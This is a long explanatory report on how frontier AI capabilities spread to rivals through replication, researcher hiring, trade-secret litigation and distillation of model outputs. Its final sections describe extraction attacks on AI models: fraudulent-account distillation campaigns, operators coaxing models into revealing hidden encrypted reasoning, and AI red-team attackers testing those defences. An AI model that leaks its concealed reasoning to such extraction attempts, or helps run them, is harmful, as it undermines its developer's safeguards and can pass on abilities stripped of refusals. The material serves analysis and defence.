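These cases may overstate how hard it is for a frontier developer to keep its knowledge to itself, partly because successful replications are much easier to see than failed ones. Cottier knew of only two groups that had explicitly set out to copy GPT-3, and one of them, EleutherAI, had not succeeded. Epoch AI picked AlphaFold 2 and o1 as examples of fast imitation, so they are not a random sample.

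Rivals also keep some of their successes secret. DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for an estimated nine months, so outsiders could not have known in that time that Gopher had overtaken GPT-3. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that is true, the best-equipped rivals are much faster than the public record suggests, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

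A rival may also have had help from the leader's own models. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek denies doing so on purpose but acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether its method depended on them, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematics model that was released a month before o1 and so could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22 percent on AIME, compared with 8 percent for a conventionally trained version. This is good evidence that the method works without copied reasoning, but 22 percent is far below R1's 80. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper, told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark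 Paper*) that other laboratories' replications suggest the method is probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the full version of o1 from December 2024, which indicates how much R1 reproduced. All scores are percentages.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 (the next year's contest, held after R1's training) | 80 | 75 |
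| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 on contest problems, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It was well behind on practical code editing and on factual knowledge, which a model mostly acquires earlier in training. DeepSeek had reproduced OpenAI's new method but not everything else that made o1 a good model, so the mathematics scores alone overstated how far it had caught up.

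In all three cases, OpenAI or DeepMind also announced the result, and rivals then tried to work out how it was done. A firm that finds a cheaper way to train its base models doesn't need to tell anyone, so its competitors may never learn that the method exists.

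## How knowledge leaves with people

A rival that would never work out a secret method itself can still hire someone who has used it. A company can search a departing employee's laptop, but the employee will still remember which experiments failed.

### Why written instructions are not enough

The best-known evidence that skill travels with people comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory built the first one in 1968 and kept the design secret for two years. The device was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had already built a basic version could build another in a few days.

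In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. By then Canadian researchers had published their design and were receiving visitors. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it. Four of the 12 links through which the technique spread were long-term moves of people.

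The papers left out details that their writers hadn't realised were important. In *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, a Physics Today interview, Collins gave the example of the wire between the laser's heavy capacitor and its top electrode, which had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those with only a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working.

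Even visiting the experts was not always enough, because they did not fully understand their own machines. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy, could not get it to work and gave up. Another laboratory struggled to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve, while an American one used aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Some hosts also held things back by answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask missed the important detail. Someone who has changed employers has an incentive to volunteer such details, because the new employer is paying for that help.

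MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, and summarised the history in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so gaps in Fuchs's documents don't account for all four years.

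Britain had the design of the original atomic bomb and several scientists who had worked on it, but it still took longer than the Americans to build one, and its weapon was significantly different. Los Alamos had employed several thousand staff, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, and the few scientists who returned to Britain could not have known everything the staff had learned. A company that hires a few researchers from a large project probably also gets only part of the know-how.

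AI should be easier to copy than a laser or a bomb, because software runs much the same for anyone who has a copy and the right hardware. DeepSeek had no equivalent of Fuchs's documents and still matched o1 on contest mathematics within four months. Tacit knowledge about AI may therefore delay a capable rival by months, rather than the years it delayed bomb designers.

### What is hard to write down about training a model

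After testing an idea on small models, developers have to judge whether the result will hold for a large one. A team that gave up after early trials as disappointing as DeepSeek's would have missed the method that produced R1. The opposite mistake is to spend heavily on scaling up an idea that helps only small models. A researcher who has seen dozens of these judgments turn out right or wrong will make better ones, but would struggle to write down a rule for them.

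Keeping a large training run going takes a different kind of experience. Meta reported that during the two months it spent training OPT-175B, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and its engineers replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's error shot up, they went back to an earlier saved copy and made the adjustments at each step smaller. Meta published these fixes, but an engineer running a different model on different hardware still has to judge whether a jump in error will pass by itself or ruin weeks of work.

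Preparing training data also takes judgement about what to discard and in what proportions to mix the rest. For reinforcement learning, developers have to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Because developers publish so little about their data, it is harder to replace experience with reading in this area.

### Where researchers have gone

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, so they knew how to train a large language model when few people did, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for the lead. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta started the French company Mistral in 2023. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Besides know-how, these companies also had to raise a great deal of money for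 compute.

People often move between established laboratories, but the movement is uneven. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These figures come from public career profiles, so they may miss people who don't update theirs, but they are consistent with Zeki's finding that Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind.

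In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to return to the frontier of AI by spending heavily. It invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the laboratory to Meta's employees, he named 11 new researchers and engineers, seven of them from OpenAI. If know-how is spread across a team, hiring a group is better than hiring one person because its members can fill gaps in each other's knowledge.

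Some researchers have moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and later became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Such moves matter most where a Chinese company lacks people with experience of frontier-scale training, but Chinese developers don't depend on them. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

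### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

An employer could try to slow these departures with a non-compete clause, which bars employees who leave from joining a competitor for a fixed period. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872.

In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Ronald Gilson (1999) argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the cluster of technology firms around Route 128, near Boston. Massachusetts enforced them, so engineers and their knowledge tended to stay at the same firm. In California, each firm lost secrets when people left but gained others when it hired, and the region as a whole became more inventive. No firm would have chosen this arrangement alone, since each would rather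 keep its own staff while hiring from the others.

The evidence partly supports Gilson's account. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters elsewhere. Outside that industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. Gilson was also explaining the success of a region rather than of any one firm in it. The leading firm benefits least when employees move between firms, because the people it loses know more than the people it can hire.

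British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. An employer can also put someone on "garden leave", paying them through a notice period while keeping them away from work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, and that six months was common for people working on Gemini, Google's main family of models.

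DeepSeek took less than a year to answer o1, so a researcher who waits a year to start a new job may remember specific recipes that are already out of date. Their judgement stays useful for longer. The company has to pay for the delay and risks putting off candidates who could work in California without one. DeepMind also has staff in California who know many of the same methods and can join a competitor immediately.

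### What a company must prove in court

A company that loses staff in California therefore has to rely mainly on trade secret law. Many American states let an employer argue that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California rejects this argument because it would bring back non-competes under another name. The former employer has to show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret improperly.

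Elon Musk's company xAI has had more success against an individual than against a rival. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of taking its entire code base. xAI said he had confessed in a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information, which was in effect a temporary non-compete. Li's lawyer had conceded that the court would issue an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), so the case is little guide to how much proof a judge would require in a contested one. Li also faced a criminal investigation.

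In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI itself. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer, and xAI alleged that two of them, including Li, had taken source code. Some had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because the complaint described what the employees had done before joining OpenAI but nothing OpenAI had done. The order against Li had weakened xAI's case. OpenAI had withdrawn its job offer, so Li never started work there, and xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used what he took.

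xAI tried again, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged Li to talk about his work at xAI. Lin dismissed the case for a second time in June and did not allow another attempt. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that the complaint described at most the passive receipt of information, which does not break federal trade secret law, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported. In July xAI gave notice of appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal expenses. If Lin's reasoning survives, companies in California can question experienced recruits fairly freely, and such conversations are how tacit knowledge usually spreads.

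If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that its code had influenced OpenAI's models. Courts sometimes infer this from how quickly a competitor develops its technology. In 2019 the self-driving car company WeRide won a court order against a competitor that had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. This inference is much weaker for frontier AI, because well-equipped laboratories often reproduce each other's results within months without stealing anything.

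Another ruling has made these cases harder for plaintiffs to win. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out Comet Technologies' $40 million trade secret verdict against XP Power and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the claimed secrets could have been discovered lawfully, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The decision binds federal courts in California, so a defendant there will not have to prove that it could have discovered an AI method lawfully.

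### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors won a criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. He was also looking for work in China and telling investors he could build an AI supercomputer like Google's.

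The trial concerned 105 documents about how Google designs, builds and connects its AI chips. To convict Ding of theft, the jury had to accept that these were trade secrets, which required Google to have taken reasonable measures to protect them. The defence pointed out that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the files, as Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. The defence also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell anything. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A company can apparently give its staff very wide access to its files and still keep trade secret protection.

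For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on all seven counts in August. The evidence of Ding's interest in working with the Chinese state dated from late 2023, months after he had copied the files, and it suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", a phrase quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

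The theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each count had carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

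The law has therefore worked best against individuals who left a record of copying files, and is much less useful against a company that hires people and learns from what they tell it.

Apple is now testing how far a company can be held responsible. In July it sued OpenAI, claiming it had worked with former Apple employees to take confidential information and speed up its consumer hardware business. In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its own former employees had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked for time to investigate before deciding whether to file counterclaims.

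### Restricting access and paying people to stay

Since the law gives employers little help, they try to limit what each person knows. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could learn about its most sensitive projects. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. Such rules also reduce the number of insiders who could steal code or weights.

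Compartments slow research. A team that cannot see another team's failed experiments may repeat them, as outsiders do. Collins likewise found that the British laser builders often did not know others were struggling with the same problem, and they made no new contacts even after he told them. He estimated that one laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to another about electrodes. A frontier laboratory wastes far more if two of its teams spend compute on the same failed approach.

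The other approach is to make leaving expensive. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Staff usually receive such awards over several years and lose what they have not yet received if they resign. This works best against poorer rivals, such as startups and universities. It does little to stop knowledge from moving between the few companies that can afford to pay recruits what they would lose.

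### How much do insiders know that matters?

Some researchers think that employees know less of importance than outsiders suppose. Buck, an AI safety researcher who works outside the companies but often talks to their staff, proposed a way to measure this in his 2026 essay *How useful is the information you get*. He compared working at a frontier company, with access to its private information, to staying outside but learning everything a few months early. He guessed that the job would be worth about two and a half months of foresight. The company employees he asked gave a similar median answer, though he did not survey them formally.

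Buck first points out that an employee sees inside only one company, and only part of it. He estimated that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Companies also release models soon after finishing them, because competition all but forces them to. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its main stage of training and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months, but Buck doubts that it could wait that long now. He also thinks that companies have few important technical secrets left, since open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data.

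Buck's estimate of two and a half months measures the value of inside knowledge to someone trying to make AI safe. He found the most value in details of how companies train models to behave well, and he considers training recipes and model designs the least useful for his purposes. But a rival would pay for those recipes and designs, so his estimate is little help in judging what a rival gains by hiring an engineer.

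Several readers disagreed with him. One argued that reading a laboratory's internal documents would teach you much less than working there, because people learn from running their own experiments and from questioning colleagues who have run others. Collins found something similar. Another reader pointed out that people inside a laboratory may be working on an idea years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Knowing which ideas a good laboratory takes seriously is valuable, even though many of them fail.

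The same reader believed that companies had kept many trade secrets, and that far more knowledge flows between laboratories than from laboratories to open developers. He found this hard to reconcile with how close open-weight models seemed to be to closed ones. The open models might have learned from closed models' outputs, they might be worse than they looked, or the secrets might not matter much. Buck had acknowledged that distillation makes open developers' methods look better than they are. A third reader agreed that there was little secret knowledge and attributed most of the closed models' advantage to compute, but thought that open models were much further behind on tasks unlike coding.

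The hiring figures fit the claim that knowledge mostly moves between laboratories, since people who leave one leading company often join another. If the claim is right, mobility keeps the leaders roughly level with each other but helps academics and open developers much less. Buck expects employees' advantage over outsiders to shrink in the short term and then perhaps grow sharply. A company that was confident of its lead and whose own AI had sped up its research could keep its best models for internal use. Rivals would then have no product to study, and gossip might stop too, which would make that company's employees far more valuable to hire.

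## How a model's outputs give its abilities away

A rival can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict each answer from its prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After enough examples, the student answers new questions much as the teacher would.

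Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but they object when a competitor distils them without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, distinguishes this "adversarial" use from the authorised kind. In the original technique, the student model learned from the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible next word. Customers normally see only the finished text. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on that text alone, but the term is still in common use.

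Reasoning traces make especially good teaching material. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace shows which approach the teacher model used and how it corrected its mistakes. Anthropic tested the difference with its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student model trained on the full traces scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. One trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent.

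OpenAI made a similar comparison in its report *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026). The teacher was a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model. One learned from the reasoning summaries that customers see and the other from the full traces, and both then had a little reinforcement learning. When the students had the most room to think, the full-trace student scored higher on two cybersecurity tests, 36.0 percent to 26.2 on ExploitBench and 38.4 to 30.6 on SEC-bench Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). With about 16,000 tokens to think in, the summary student scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0 percent to 13.6, perhaps because the full-trace student had learned to reason at greater length than that limit allowed.

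Copying a model's weights gives a rival more than distillation does, because the copy keeps all of the model's abilities. A distiller gets only the model's answers, so it must supply its own base model and pay to train it. The student model then mostly learns the abilities that the prompts exercised. But stealing weights requires a break-in or an insider, while a distiller can start with an ordinary account. The student may not inherit the original model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that a student can learn to find software flaws without learning to refuse people who would exploit them.

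### R1 and its smaller students

DeepSeek used outputs from R1 to train several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The results depended heavily on the size of the student model. Epoch AI compiled the scores, in percent.

| Model | Weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion in use at a time | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
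| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 has 671 billion weights, though it uses only some of them for each token, and even the largest student is about a twentieth of its total size. That student scored within eight points of R1 on AIME. The smallest student scored 51 points below R1 on AIME but only 13 below it on MATH, which has easier problems. The smallest student's GPQA score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

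A small model has fewer weights in which to store facts and procedures. It can copy the style of a reasoning trace without getting every step right, and errors accumulate over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent. Models can catch some of their own errors, so overall success depends less strictly on per-step accuracy than this, but accumulating errors help explain why scores fall most on the hardest test.

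Distillation still gave these small models abilities they could hardly have learned alone. DeepSeek's early trials of reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model had brought no real improvement, whereas the distilled Qwen model of that size solved more than half of the AIME problems. Distillation also took little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens.

Distillation reduced the compute the students needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but by only several times on GPQA. Epoch AI finds this gap suspicious, because a developer can tune a distilled model to particular tests without making it good in general. It thinks the saving across a broad range of abilities is perhaps several-fold, but says the evidence is patchy. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation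 was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

A student also needs practice of its own, because the teacher's traces mostly show what to do after the teacher's mistakes, and the student will make different ones. Reinforcement learning lets the student learn from its own mistakes on practice tasks, but the developer has to build those tasks and pay for the computing. In OpenAI's experiment, the student trained on summaries scored 1.5 percent on SEC-bench Pro before reinforcement learning and 30.6 percent afterwards. That gain is far bigger than the advantage of training on full traces instead of summaries.

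### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 the three leading American developers all complained about distillation. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says that Google reported a single campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, and that OpenAI told Congress DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

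DeepSeek's campaign targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which gave it a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. Moonshot focused on coding and the use of software tools, then tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax, by far the heaviest user, also targeted coding. When Anthropic released a new model mid-campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

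Reports of distillation became more frequent over the summer. In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, Tom's Hardware reported. In July the American government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop its new Kimi K3, and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). On September 8th the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Two days later Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated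 model-distillation campaign* on September 30th.

| Accused | Accuser | Activity reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, April to June |
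| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | Anthropic, September | 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| People working for Moonshot, and others unidentified | OpenAI, September | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July |

The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. OpenAI's numbers are much smaller because it counted only attempts to extract hidden reasoning over two days. It did not say how many succeeded. By 28 July it had found 15,000 suspicious users.

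Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so laboratories there use resellers that spread requests across thousands of accounts, many of them under false identities. Some resellers also keep their customers' conversations and sell them, so a developer can buy a model's answers without querying the model. Anthropic also said that some laboratories had passed their own users' requests to Claude without telling the users, and that some exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals and multinational companies.

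### Is distillation the core of these firms' work?

The agencies made a stronger claim than Anthropic did. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategies, while Anthropic had said in February that these companies' advances depended on it "in significant part". The agencies based their claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount of data a company collected doesn't show how much of its model's ability came from that data.

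Some of the dates also fit poorly. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | Spring 2025 |
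| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI release name. Of the ten that do, eight came out after R1, and three of those came out after the period when DeepSeek supposedly used them. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so some of the eight later models could have contributed to the updates. They could not have contributed to the original R1, whose method other laboratories have since repeated.

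The case against Moonshot has a milder version of the same problem. The agencies say it extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic also wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models. But Moonshot released K3 in mid-July 2026, weeks after Fable 5 came out. That is too little time to train a large base model but enough to improve one, since DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning runs for R1 took less than 12 days. Fable's answers may have improved K3 at the end of its training, but they can't have been its foundation. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and build on.

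Outsiders have had little evidence to check. Anthropic described the kinds of records behind its February accusations but did not publish the records themselves. They included internet addresses, details attached to requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and timings that fitted MiniMax's product plans. OpenAI said Moonshot's people were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity but offered no technical evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The accusers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, which already supported export controls, argues that distillation at scale strengthens the case for them because it requires advanced chips.

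It still seems likely that Chinese developers have made heavy use of American models. Several companies have reported it separately, and Anthropic says partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times what it takes to distil R1, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, by contrast, make up less than 1 percent of the February total and would provide little material for the core of a model's training, although they cover only one teacher model over a limited period.

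*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one of the ways Chinese developers get round their growing shortage of compute. Epoch AI agrees that it is probably their most effective one, but tentatively guesses that it reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. On that estimate, distillation is much more than a supplement, but the companies still have to build their own base models, run their own experiments and do their own reinforcement learning.

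### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson said the U.S. government wanted to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. DeepSeek had already denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Johnson's article on the July campaign included no response from Moonshot.

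The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing had already made this point in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their outputs. The ministry defends the technique but does not address the fake accounts.

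### Terms, account checks and altered answers

The easiest defence is a rule in the terms of use. OpenAI introduced a revised policy on the same day as its November report that forbids customers from using its models or their outputs to build a substitute. The ban covers writing training data and practice tasks, grading answers and selecting data, even when the customer does the work for somebody else. Companies that resell direct access to the models now need OpenAI's approval, but developers who only build the models into an app do not.

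To enforce such rules, a company has to find out who its customers are. Companies look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill coming from many accounts. Most requests in a campaign look innocent on their own, such as a request to analyse some data. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. But according to the law and policy journal Just Security, Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed in with unrelated customers, and new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

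The three agencies also advised companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen data is less useful for training another model. But a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies say that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the alterations might do more harm to honest customers, who don't check. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards that would make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate users. Companies can also share the signs of a distillation campaign with one another, or keep their best models unreleased.

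### Hiding the reasoning

The companies have put most of their recent effort into protecting reasoning traces. They hid the traces from view, but in July operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce encrypted reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or entering OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has since fixed the fault. It has also trained its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and added programs that check the models' inputs and outputs, including anything a model passes to outside software.

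For its November report, OpenAI had six AI models attack its defences and adjust their tactics based on the responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original September safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For reasoning about the current prompt, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A test with AI attackers also doesn't cover every method people might invent, and the July method was new to OpenAI.

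Even a 0.2 percent success rate would yield about 300,000 traces if a campaign made as many extraction attempts as Alibaba allegedly had exchanges with Claude. To prevent this, company staff would have to catch the accounts early, and they may be getting faster at it. Anthropic has closed some accounts within two hours of an attack.

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimated from real traffic that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A company can count only the extraction it notices, so the true reduction may be smaller.

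Even perfect concealment would protect only part of what a model can teach. In Anthropic's experiment, the student trained only on summaries still reached 71.8 percent, although some of that may have come from its earlier training. A distiller can also collect final answers and finished code, or ask the teacher to grade the student's work. It can switch to a teacher with weaker defences too, which is why Anthropic wants other developers to adopt defences like its own.

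These protections burden honest customers. Some programs shorten or edit the earlier part of a long conversation to save money. With GPT-6.2, such a change discards the reasoning that followed it, so the model has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes produces a worse answer. Anthropic also made some developers update their software. It says its system wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but it now charges for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. OpenAI's report gave no figure for wrongful blocks.

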